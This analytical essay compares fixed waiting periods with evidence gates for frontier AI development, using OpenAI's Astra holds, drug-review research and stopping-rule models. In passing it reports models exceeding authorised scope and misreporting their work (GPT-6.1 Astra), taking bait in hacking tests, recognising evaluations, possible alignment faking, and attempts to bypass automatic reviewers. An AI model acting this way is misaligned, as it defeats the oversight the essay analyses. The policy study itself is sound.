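| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
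| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

The last row shows that a single postponement achieves little if research carries on. Anthropic's next training run will start six weeks late, but it can presumably use whatever its researchers discover in the meantime, which would make up most of the lost time. Lifland suspects that the model slightly underestimates the resulting delay. Even so, a 14-day wait repeated for every model would have several times the effect of one six-week postponement.

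A simplified version of the feedback explains why the total delay is longer than the wait itself. Suppose that the speed of research is proportional to the capability x of the models that do it. Then

dx/dt = r·x(t),

and capability grows exponentially at rate r. If a rule makes researchers use models that are at least L days old, the equation becomes

dx/dt = r·x(t − L).

Growth is still exponential, but at a lower rate s, which satisfies s = r·e^(−sL). The table shows how long capability takes to double for three invented starting speeds.

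| Doubling time without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 129 days | 157 days |
| 30 days | 39 days | 60 days |
| 10 days | 17 days | 34 days |

In the first row, a 60-day wait adds 37 days to every doubling, so the total delay after four doublings is about 146 days. In the last row, the same wait more than triples the time each doubling takes. A fixed wait therefore slows a fast feedback loop considerably but hardly affects a slow one. This supports Amodei's description, quoted by Gould and Bostock, of the waiting period as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". A 14-day wait has a similar but much weaker effect.

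The equation leaves out human researchers, chip supply and everything else that contributes to progress. If AI contributes little, a wait will have little effect on the pace. METR attributed around 80% of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to the company's own use of AI, according to techtrenches.dev. If the pace has doubled, removing AI's entire contribution to the speed-up would bring it down from 2 to about 1.2 times the old rate. A wait would slow progress far less, because researchers lose only the newest model's improvement over the previous one.

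The 126 days are best treated as a rough guess. Lifland describes his figures as medians of wide distributions with high uncertainty. He also assumes, generously by his own account, that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's proposed law would cover only significant improvements, so its effect would probably be smaller. Gould and Bostock's result and Lifland's don't independently confirm each other, because both come from the same group's modelling. No one has been able to test a model of full automation against experience, because full automation hasn't happened yet.

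### Long enough for what?

Both sets of estimates have been used mainly to argue that the proposed waits are too short. In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock reply that his proposed 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months. In their results, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by 2.6 days for the shorter wait and 2.1 days for the longer one, so extra days become less effective. A one-year delay would therefore require a wait of at least six months.

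annawang cites an AI Futures Project proposal for a wait of about that length, which would allow only models trained at least nine months earlier to take part in AI research. At 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, a nine-month wait would produce a delay of about 19 months, although the ratio would probably be lower for such a long wait. Lifland thinks even a delay like this would be too short, because he believes making the risk very small will take many years. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

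Häggström reaches a similar view of the 14-day wait using arithmetic rather than a computer model. He assumes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that all progress halts during each wait. The six waits then add up to 84 days, less than three months. He means both assumptions to favour Anthropic, and the second does, because progress would actually continue during the waits. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days, which allows for continuing research, is less than half of his.

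Häggström also objects that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone but adopts only 14 for his own company. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. Amodei would answer that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

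Amodei calls the initial 14-day wait a small first step and says that Anthropic may lengthen it over time. He argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. That is true, and it matters if the company uses the two weeks to look for faults that the model could pass on. But the argument is weak if the aim is to give society more time, because a month or so is unlikely to make much difference to laws, institutions or unsolved research problems. Another advantage of starting small, according to Lifland, is that a company gets practice with a technique it may need later. A trial run could show, for instance, how often researchers disagree about what counts as capability work.

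Much of the dispute is about what the wait is for. If the purpose is to examine a model before it is used to develop its successor, the right length depends on how long the examination takes, and the incidents of 2026 suggest two or three months rather than two weeks. Giving society as a whole an extra year or more would require a much longer wait, or additional measures. Amodei himself would add capability checkpoints, which block more capable models until their safeguards match their capabilities.

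### When a minimum becomes a deadline

A 60-day minimum wait prevents a decision before day 60, whereas a 60-day deadline requires one by then. American drug regulation shows how a deadline can affect the people who have to decide.

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency aims to review most applications within a set time, originally 12 months for standard applications and six for urgent ones. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals then became concentrated in the weeks before the deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by the manufacturer for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the agency's most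 serious kind.

Withdrawals are rare, so the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% range for the first estimate is 1.3 to 27.8. The comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which had taken even longer to review. This counts against the explanation that difficult drugs take longer to review and so end up close to the deadline.

FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors, and that they found no significant link after correcting them. The researchers revised their data and maintained that the link was still there. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found that approvals piled up just before the deadline and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. Carpenter and his colleagues also inferred from the records of the agency's advisory committees that deadlines may cut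 short the last stage of discussion. The evidence that deadlines change the timing of decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lead to more dangerous drugs, but more than one analysis supports the second finding.

A minimum wait may come to work as a deadline if everyone in a company expects the new model on day 15, even though the wait doesn't force anyone to hurry. Research teams will plan around that date, and a tester with an unexplained result on day 13 will face pressure to settle it in two days. In one respect the tester's position is worse than the drug reviewer's. The FDA can meet its deadline by rejecting a drug or asking for more data, but under a pure fixed wait the model becomes available on day 15 unless somebody intervenes.

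Longer waits reduce this pressure but don't remove it, since a developer can plan a release for day 61 as easily as for day 15. It would help more if testers could pause the wait while they investigate something, or if an agency could extend it for a particular model. The agency in Amodei's proposal could lengthen the waiting period, but the passage that Häggström and Lifland quote doesn't specify whether it could do so for one worrying model or only for all models. If it could extend the wait for a single model based on that model's test results, the length of the wait would depend partly on evidence.

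## How does an evidence gate set the length of the wait?

With an evidence gate, the wait lasts as long as it takes to collect the evidence, whereas a fixed wait is the same length whether a model passes every test on day five or fails them all.

An evidence gate needs a trigger that closes it, a list of evidence that reopens it, a judge who decides whether the evidence is good enough, and a consequence if it isn't. OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has all four. The gate closes when a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of ability in one of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. It opens when the company has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. Without adequate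 safeguards, OpenAI may not release a model at the High level or continue developing one at the Critical level.

The slowest piece of evidence determines how long the gate stays closed. Suppose a gate requires an expert assessment that takes 20 days and a new safeguard that takes 14 days to build and 5 to test. If work on both starts on the same day, the evidence is complete on day 20. If the safeguard fails its test and the engineers have to start again, the evidence is not complete until day 38.

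The developer doesn't necessarily lose all that time, because it can start collecting evidence before it is ready for the next step. If R is the day when it could otherwise take that step, and E is the day when the evidence is complete, then

wait = E − R, or zero if the evidence is complete first.

A developer that is ready on day 30 would wait eight days if the safeguard fails once, and not at all if it works the first time. An evidence gate therefore gives developers a reason to test early, but it may add no time for observation.

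### How often companies test

An evidence gate can delay a model only if somebody tests it. The first company frameworks tied testing to effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better methods. A company that trains twice as efficiently on the same chips has doubled its effective compute. The table converts the rules into days by assuming that effective compute grows tenfold a year, a figure invented for illustration.

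| Company | Framework published | Test each time effective compute grows | Days between tests at tenfold growth a year | Also test after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 4 times | 220 | Three months |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 2 times | 110 | – |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 6 times | 284 | Three months of fine-tuning progress |

The increase in compute between tests matters because some abilities appear suddenly. Researchers had already seen in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerge fully over a fivefold increase in compute. If a developer tested after every sixfold increase, such an ability could emerge fully between two tests.

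Anthropic and Google DeepMind added time limits because a model can also improve through fine-tuning or better tools, without a larger training run. Anthropic extended its limit to six months in October 2024. By early 2026, OpenAI was releasing a model about every 49 days, so a model could be released and replaced between two scheduled tests even if they were only three months apart.

Later rules mostly tie testing to events in a model's development and use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes the usual pattern as testing during training, before deployment and after it. OpenAI's reviews between stages follow this approach, as do the deadlines in Anthropic's policy that led to the Mythos dispute.

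OpenAI still has one rule based on the calendar, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under European and Californian law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company must reconsider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training or new connections to other software increase the risk. At one release every 49 days, OpenAI would release nearly four models in six months.

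If a rule ties tests to events such as releases, a company that releases more often must test more often. But the rule does not limit how much a model can change between two events. A long training run might add several dangerous abilities before the next review unless the rule also requires tests during the run.

In December 2025 METR found that nine of the 12 published company policies, all but those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA, covered the timing and frequency of evaluations. That count shows only that a rule exists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The median was 17% for risk analysis and evaluation, and 21% for risk treatment, which includes continuous monitoring.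 The researchers acknowledge that low scores are to be expected in such a young industry. They also graded written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do.

### GPT-6 Astra: held for four weeks

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. A Critical model can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessment. OpenAI closed the evidence gate on suspicion because proof would have taken several more weeks.

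| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI's largest planned training run and many other Astra jobs were still on hold |
| 28 August | The large training run restarted |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI began the rollout |

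Release therefore came 27 days after the hold began. A 60-day wait starting on the same day would have lasted until 6 October. But the gate didn't cause the whole delay. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was some weeks late partly because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and partly because OpenAI took extra time on safety.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. Training and tests that already met the new security standard could continue, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the more secure systems first.

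Two gates operated at once, one on Astra's release and the other on training its future versions. The second applied to reinforcement learning (RL), the stage in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the largest run would wait while smaller ones produced "more evidence of alignment". When the company announced the restart, it gave a slightly different reason, that new safety and security requirements were now in place. It is easier to show that a requirement is in place than that a model behaves well, and OpenAI didn't specify which results from the smaller runs it had based the decision on.

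The evidence about Astra's abilities became more worrying during the hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer underneath. It also found a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI released the model because it had become more confident in the safeguards, and it reported three main comparisons with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol:

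- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, and Sol refused 59%.
- In simulated hacking tests with bait outside the assigned task, Sol went for the bait in 56% of cases and Astra never did.
- When an automatic reviewer blocked an action, Astra never tried to get round it.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI measured them all itself. If attempts to trick the model were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once 59% of the time. In practice, OpenAI also uses separate filters and watches high-risk accounts more closely. The post doesn't give the number of bait tests. If there were 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three.

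The figures also compare Astra with Sol, whereas the decision to open the gate depended on how Astra's safety had changed between August and September. Astra may have behaved better than Sol from the start. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably and added monitoring, but published no scores from 7 August to compare with those from 1 September. It also gave no pass mark for any of the tests, so outsiders can't tell what score would have kept the gate closed.

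Even then, OpenAI first gave Astra's most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access after seeing how the testers used them.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a model that never came out

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, gave two reasons in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, and it didn't report its work to users well enough. Jain described a trade-off between respecting limits and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up than earlier models, which may be part of why it exceeded its limits.

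Neither fault falls under the Preparedness Framework's three areas. OpenAI was applying an additional standard, which probably made the release decision safer but harder to predict from its published rules.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days later, on 17 November. OpenAI had replaced the model that failed instead of gathering enough evidence to clear it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with performance and prices, and compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language news report, the new model kept the Critical rating for cybersecurity and became OpenAI's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. The risk ratings therefore don't explain why 6.2 could come out when 6.1 could not.

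To check the decision, an outsider would need both models' scores on staying within scope and reporting honestly, along with the standard that 6.1 missed. Without these, an outsider can't tell whether the other model was better or was held to a lower standard.

The hold lengthened the wait between models. GPT-6 Astra was the latest Astra model for 75 days, while the typical gap between OpenAI's releases in early 2026 was 49 days. OpenAI also paused some of its training that autumn, so the gate on 6.1 may account for only part of the difference. In its post explaining the stage reviews, published the day after the release, OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases down.

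### Evidence before training

A gate on release doesn't protect anyone from a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it, as happened in the Hugging Face attack. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed an earlier gate, on training itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

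A safety case has to explain why the evidence as a whole, including test scores, supports the conclusion. Under the proposal, it would cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the developer isolates the model, and how monitors would catch bad behaviour if both measures failed. In the review described by 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, a colleague from outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run.

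The gate can also close again after a run has started. If a newly discovered problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case, the company has to be ready to pause every run that relies on that case. Monitoring works similarly over much shorter periods. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

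The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only RL training. A company could follow them and still use or release the finished model too early, unless another gate covered that step.

Amodei's capability checkpoints would apply the idea to the whole industry at agreed levels of ability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded his waiting-period proposals, Amodei (2026) says the goal is to give companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so.

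A checkpoint causes a wait when a developer's models reach it before the safeguards are ready. Suppose, for illustration, that a checkpoint comes every five points on Epoch AI's index. At 14 points a year, a developer would reach a new one every 130 days. If it needed 100 days to prepare the safeguards for each checkpoint, and started as soon as it had passed the previous one, it would never have to stop. If it needed 200 days, it would stop for 70 days at every checkpoint. If research then doubled in speed but safety work didn't, each stop would lengthen to 135 days. Evidence gates therefore lengthen the wait automatically when research speeds up and safety work doesn't, which a fixed wait can't do.

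Somebody still has to choose the levels and decide what counts as adequate. OpenAI made a similar proposal in early December, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post. The first check would examine how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify what level would trigger the check or what a developer would have to do to pass.

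### A gate that opens on the first day

The most obvious weakness of a gate is that it may not produce a wait. A model that stays below every danger threshold needs no additional safeguards, so the developer can release it as soon as the tests are done, which may take only hours if they are automated. But if the thresholds are in the wrong place, or a problem takes weeks to appear, people should have watched the model for longer.

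A gate can avoid this by requiring evidence from use. Suppose a rule demands 95% confidence that an AI agent causes a serious incident less than once in a million hours of work. By the rule of three, the developer needs three million hours without an incident. Ten thousand agents working around the clock would reach that total in 12.5 days, which would be enough if people noticed every incident immediately. With the average detection lag of 60 days used earlier, the gate could open only after about 43 days. If better monitoring cut the average lag to two days, the gate could open after about 14.5 days.

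A gate like this can't open on the first day, and it rewards a developer for finding problems faster. It can control only the steps that follow a model's first use, such as wider access or the next training run. The main difficulty is that nobody knows the detection lag in advance, and a developer that assumes too short a lag will open the gate too early.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It found that better results on the new tests also led to safer behaviour in real use. So a problem that the gate didn't originally test for can become one of its criteria, if somebody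 notices it while few people are exposed.

### Problems that nobody listed

An evidence gate blocks a model only if the model fails one of the checks on its list. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The companies' policies concentrate on familiar categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A company can block a model for a reason outside its main framework, as the case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows, but only if someone chooses to.

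Open-ended testing can help if the gate requires experts to spend a set amount of time looking for problems without a script. This requirement is partly a fixed wait. The rule has to specify the testers' effort because nobody can define in advance what evidence an unknown problem would produce.

### Tests that stop measuring

Even a good test becomes less useful over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws in the V8 browser engine that had become public more recently. With only 20 flaws, each success adds five percentage points to a model's score.

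A perfect score on a test of dangerous ability is a good reason to close a gate. But the next model can't score above 100% even if it is twice as dangerous, so the developer has to find harder tests or rely more on expert judgement. Both take time, and if the gate doesn't allow for that time, the developer may fall back on the old test because its result is available.

Good results are also weaker evidence if a model can recognise tests. Suppose it recognises 90% of them and always behaves well in those. A thousand clean results then include only about 100 informative ones, and the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour rises from 0.3% to 3%. More tests of the same kind lower that bound slowly, or not at all if the model recognises every test.

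This matters for Astra's perfect record with the bait, because a model that suspects a trap has good reason to leave the bait alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on whether the model reasons about being evaluated or only pretends to be aligned, and on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating the company's real internal coding work. Tests built from real work should be harder for a model to identify. Under OpenAI's training guidelines, developers would also track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which this blocks further progress, so a gate would stay closed when its evidence had become unreliable.

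### When the developer is the judge

The people who judge the evidence at OpenAI work for the company or sit on a board committee of the foundation behind it. Insiders know the model best and can act overnight, as they did on 6 August. But the same leaders are responsible for revenue and for keeping up with rivals, and every week the gate stays closed causes them a measurable loss.

Developers can also keep retesting a model until it passes. Suppose a model that should fail has a one in five chance of passing an imperfect set of tests. If the developer adjusts it slightly after each failure and its chance of passing stays the same, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A developer could do this in good faith, believing that each adjustment had fixed the problem, and an outsider who saw only the last result would find it convincing.

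Company policies offer little protection against this. Of the 12 policies Stelling and colleagues examined, seven scored zero on involving internal auditors, and most use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. A company can also change the consequence set out in its policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

Publishing the criteria before the tests would make such changes visible. A developer could commit, for example, to releasing a model only if it refuses at least 95% of a specified set of harmful requests, and to reporting every failed attempt. Under this invented standard, Astra's 91.5% would have been too low for release. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A company that adopted its peers' best existing practices would score 54% overall.

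Developers may train models to pass the exact test if its criteria are published, but keeping some questions secret weakens outside scrutiny. The law can also discourage precise criteria. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep its wording vague.

Outside evaluators can use secret tests and see the failed attempts. OpenAI promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra, and its system card includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have broader, continuing access, similar to an employee's. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. They would report incidents and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them.

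Outside reviewers can report on a gate without controlling it. Amodei's evaluators would verify that a company keeps its commitments, and OpenAI's auditors would get enough access to check whether a safety case holds up. But in OpenAI's proposal, the veto belongs to the company's senior leaders, so a training run could go ahead over an auditor's objection if all those leaders disagreed with the auditor.

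## Which rule makes fewer mistakes, and when is it worth waiting longer?

If people use a model during a fixed wait, they may find flaws that nobody thought to test for, while the tests at an evidence gate can find flaws that two months of ordinary use would never reveal. Counting the flaws each rule misses in the same case shows how much each kind of evidence contributes.

### One model under three rules

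Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 10% chance of a flaw that only tests can reveal, and that tests catch such a flaw 80% of the time. The model also has a separate 10% chance of a flaw that appears only in use, after an exponentially distributed delay averaging 60 days. People use the model from the first day, while its developer waits to take the next scaling step. A rule misses a flaw if nobody finds it before the developer takes that step.

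With no wait and no tests, the developer would miss 0.2 flaws per model on average, or 20 in every 100 models. The three rules compare as follows:

- 60-day wait, no tests: 0.1 + 0.1 × e^(−60/60) = 0.137
- gate passed on day 14: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × e^(−14/60) = 0.099
- both together: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × e^(−60/60) = 0.057

The table repeats the calculation for other average delays. The last column shows how many flaws the developer avoids by adding the 60-day wait to the gate.

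| Average delay before use reveals the flaw | 60-day wait, no tests | Gate passed on day 14 | Both | Avoided by adding the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.100 | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| 35 days | 0.118 | 0.087 | 0.038 | 0.049 |
| 60 days | 0.137 | 0.099 | 0.057 | 0.042 |
| 120 days | 0.161 | 0.109 | 0.081 | 0.028 |

If the delay averages ten days, most of the flaws that use can reveal have already appeared by the time the gate opens on day 14. Adding the 60-day wait then avoids 2.4 flaws per 100 models instead of 4.2, and a 30-day wait would provide four-fifths of that benefit. The benefit also shrinks when the delay is very long, because 60 days is too short to reveal much. It is largest when the delay averages about 32 days, close to the 35-day average for the four recent incidents with known detection lags.

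The gate beats the 60-day wait here only because the tests are good. The wait's 46 extra days of use uncover 4.2 flaws per 100 models, so if the tests caught fewer than 42% of the ten flaws they look for, the wait would be the better rule.

Waiting reduces missed flaws only if people use or test the model during the wait. If the model sits unused and untested for the 60 days, the developer still misses 0.2 flaws per model, the same as with no wait. Likewise, Anthropic's 14-day wait helps only if somebody is already using the model for real work.

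Holding back a sound model is also a mistake. In this example 81% of models have neither flaw, and adding the wait to the gate delays each of them by 46 days. Over 100 models, that adds up to about 3,700 days of delay to avoid 4.2 flaws, or about 2.4 years per flaw. That much delay is well worth accepting to avoid a model that helps somebody start an epidemic, but far too much to avoid a chatbot that flatters people.

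### When to stop waiting

The same reasoning gives a rule for how long to wait. Suppose that each day of waiting costs c, and that taking the next step with an undetected flaw costs L more than finding the flaw first. Let p(t) be the remaining chance of a flaw after t days in which none has appeared, and m the average delay before one does. If there is a flaw, it has a chance of about 1/m of appearing on any given day. One more day of waiting therefore saves p(t) × L/m on average, and the developer should wait while

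p(t) × L/m > c.

Each quiet day lowers p(t). By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability,

p(t) = p(0)e^(−t/m) ÷ [1 − p(0) + p(0)e^(−t/m)].

The benefit of another day therefore keeps falling, so the developer should stop as soon as it no longer covers the cost. Solving for that day gives

t = m × ln[ p(0)/(1 − p(0)) × (L/(cm) − 1) ],

or no wait at all if the result is negative.

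Suppose that p(0) is 10%, m is 60 days, and a missed flaw does as much harm as 6,000 days of delay. On the first day, waiting one more day prevents as much expected harm as 0.1 × 6,000/60, or ten, days of delay would cause. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the remaining chance of a flaw has fallen to 1%, which takes about 144 days. Here are the results for other values, again starting from a 10% chance.

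| Cost of a missed flaw, in days of delay | m = 10 days | m = 60 days | m = 120 days | m = 360 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 19 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 31 days | 77 days | 67 days | 0 |
| 6,000 | 42 days | 144 days | 203 days | 200 days |
| 60,000 | 65 days | 283 days | 482 days | 1,049 days |

Even large disagreements about L have a limited effect on the wait when flaws appear quickly. With m at 60 days, someone who thinks a missed flaw is as bad as 60,000 days of delay should wait 283 days, compared with 144 days for someone who thinks it is as bad as 6,000. Cutting m from 60 days to ten shortens the 144-day wait to 42 days.

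If flaws appear very slowly, the rule may give a wait of zero, even though the flaws are just as harmful. With m at 360 days and L at 2,000, each day of waiting is too unlikely to reveal a flaw to justify the delay. The developer then needs better tests or monitoring, because waiting is a poor way to find such a flaw.

Nobody knows p(0), m or L for a real model, so these figures can't justify a particular number of days in a law. Rivals also affect L and c, which the formula treats as fixed. The formula is more useful for finding out what people disagree about when they want different waits.

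### Does evidence come from time or from use?

Economists have used the same formula for p(t) to study how quickly society should adopt a risky technology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) describe an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster. After a disaster, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. The longer nothing goes wrong, the less likely a disaster becomes, so it is best to adopt the technology gradually, starting where the damage would be smallest, and to speed up later.

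Their numerical example starts with a 20% estimated chance of disaster and assumes that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Full adoption then takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the new technology grows faster. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the potential damage grows with the technology's abilities, while a short delay gives up only a small part of a much richer future. But the 20-year average is an assumption, and it is about 120 times as long as the 60-day delay used above, so the example is better evidence for gradual adoption than for waiting decades.

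Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same speed whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that some harms appear only through use. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm during the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so society learns nothing about harms in that period if nobody uses it.

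When society can reverse adoption, this favours going faster. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, does damage of 4 per period if it turns out to be harmful, and that the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If full adoption reveals the truth, society can stop after one bad period, and the expected value is

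1 − 4μ + 0.9(1 − μ),

where μ is the chance of harm. This is positive up to a chance of about 39%. (The threshold formula printed in the January 2024 manuscript would give 61%, but it doesn't follow from the manuscript's own expression for the payoff.) Between 25% and 39%, society accepts an expected loss at first because the information is worth it.

If society can't reverse its adoption of AI, how quickly it should adopt depends on how optimistic it is at the start. An optimistic society should slow down, because good news may soon make full adoption safer. A pessimistic society that would otherwise avoid AI may want to adopt a little of it to learn more.

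Gans assumes that full adoption reveals any harm before the second decision. But more users would not make a slow harm appear sooner. If a flaw takes 60 days on average to appear, it has a 44% chance of still being hidden after 49 days.

The two arguments can be reconciled for frontier models, because the model people use and the model that has to wait can be different. A developer could release its current model widely and hold back the next scaling step until the evidence is in, as Patel's 90 days in public use would require. This works best if the developer can undo the release. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, but nobody can recall weights that were free to download, or undo a theft that a model has helped commit. Tests for harms like these should come before wide use.

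### What a day of waiting costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the harm from delay in human lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people alive today. It assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average, or about 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing. On those assumptions, launching it immediately is better for them than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is no higher than 97%.

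Waiting can be better than either if safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tabulates the best delay for many combinations of initial risk and safety progress. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months, and the risk at launch is still almost 19%. If the risk halves every year, the best delay is 2.6 years, and the risk at launch is about 3%. Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves so little, and very slow flaws favour one under the stopping rule for the same reason.

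Bostrom also compared a delay fixed in advance with a policy that responds to test results. The policy improved the outcome in all eight of his scenarios, but by at most 3.6% on his measure of welfare. In one scenario, it brought the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2, at slightly higher risk. In another, it postponed the average launch from 1.5 years to 3 and cut the risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. The gains are small partly because he assumed tests were infrequent and not very sensitive, and they depend on decision-makers acting on the results.

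We can put his cost of delay into the stopping rule. A disaster that killed all 8 billion people would take as many lives as about 47,000 days of ordinary deaths. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of a flaw that would cause such a disaster, and that the flaw takes 60 days on average to appear. Even if every day of waiting delayed superintelligence by a full day, the developer should wait about 124 days. With a 0.1% chance, the developer shouldn't wait at all.

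But research continues with older models during a wait, so one day of waiting at one scaling step probably delays superintelligence by much less than a day, as Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's pretraining delay suggests. If each day of waiting delayed superintelligence by a tenth of a day, even the 0.1% chance would justify waiting about 124 days. Concern for people now dying is therefore a weak argument against waiting a few months at a dangerous step, though it is a strong one against stopping AI for decades.

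Bostrom disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about what large benefits imply. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, nobody dies while society waits, so a short delay matters little when the future is rich. In Bostrom's model, many of the people who would have benefited die during the wait. He leaves future generations out of his analysis and acknowledges that counting them can justify very long delays if the delays reduce the risk of extinction.

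Waiting can itself be dangerous, because the current model stays in use. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, values a month of waiting by multiplying the safety knowledge gained by the danger still ahead and subtracting the danger from the current model during that month. He applies this to an 18-month period in which AI research accelerates until AI outperforms top human experts. A month of waiting at the start is worth more than twice as much if the computing power freed from capability research goes into safety research. By month 16, waiting with the usual amount of safety research increases the total risk, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the danger lies ahead.

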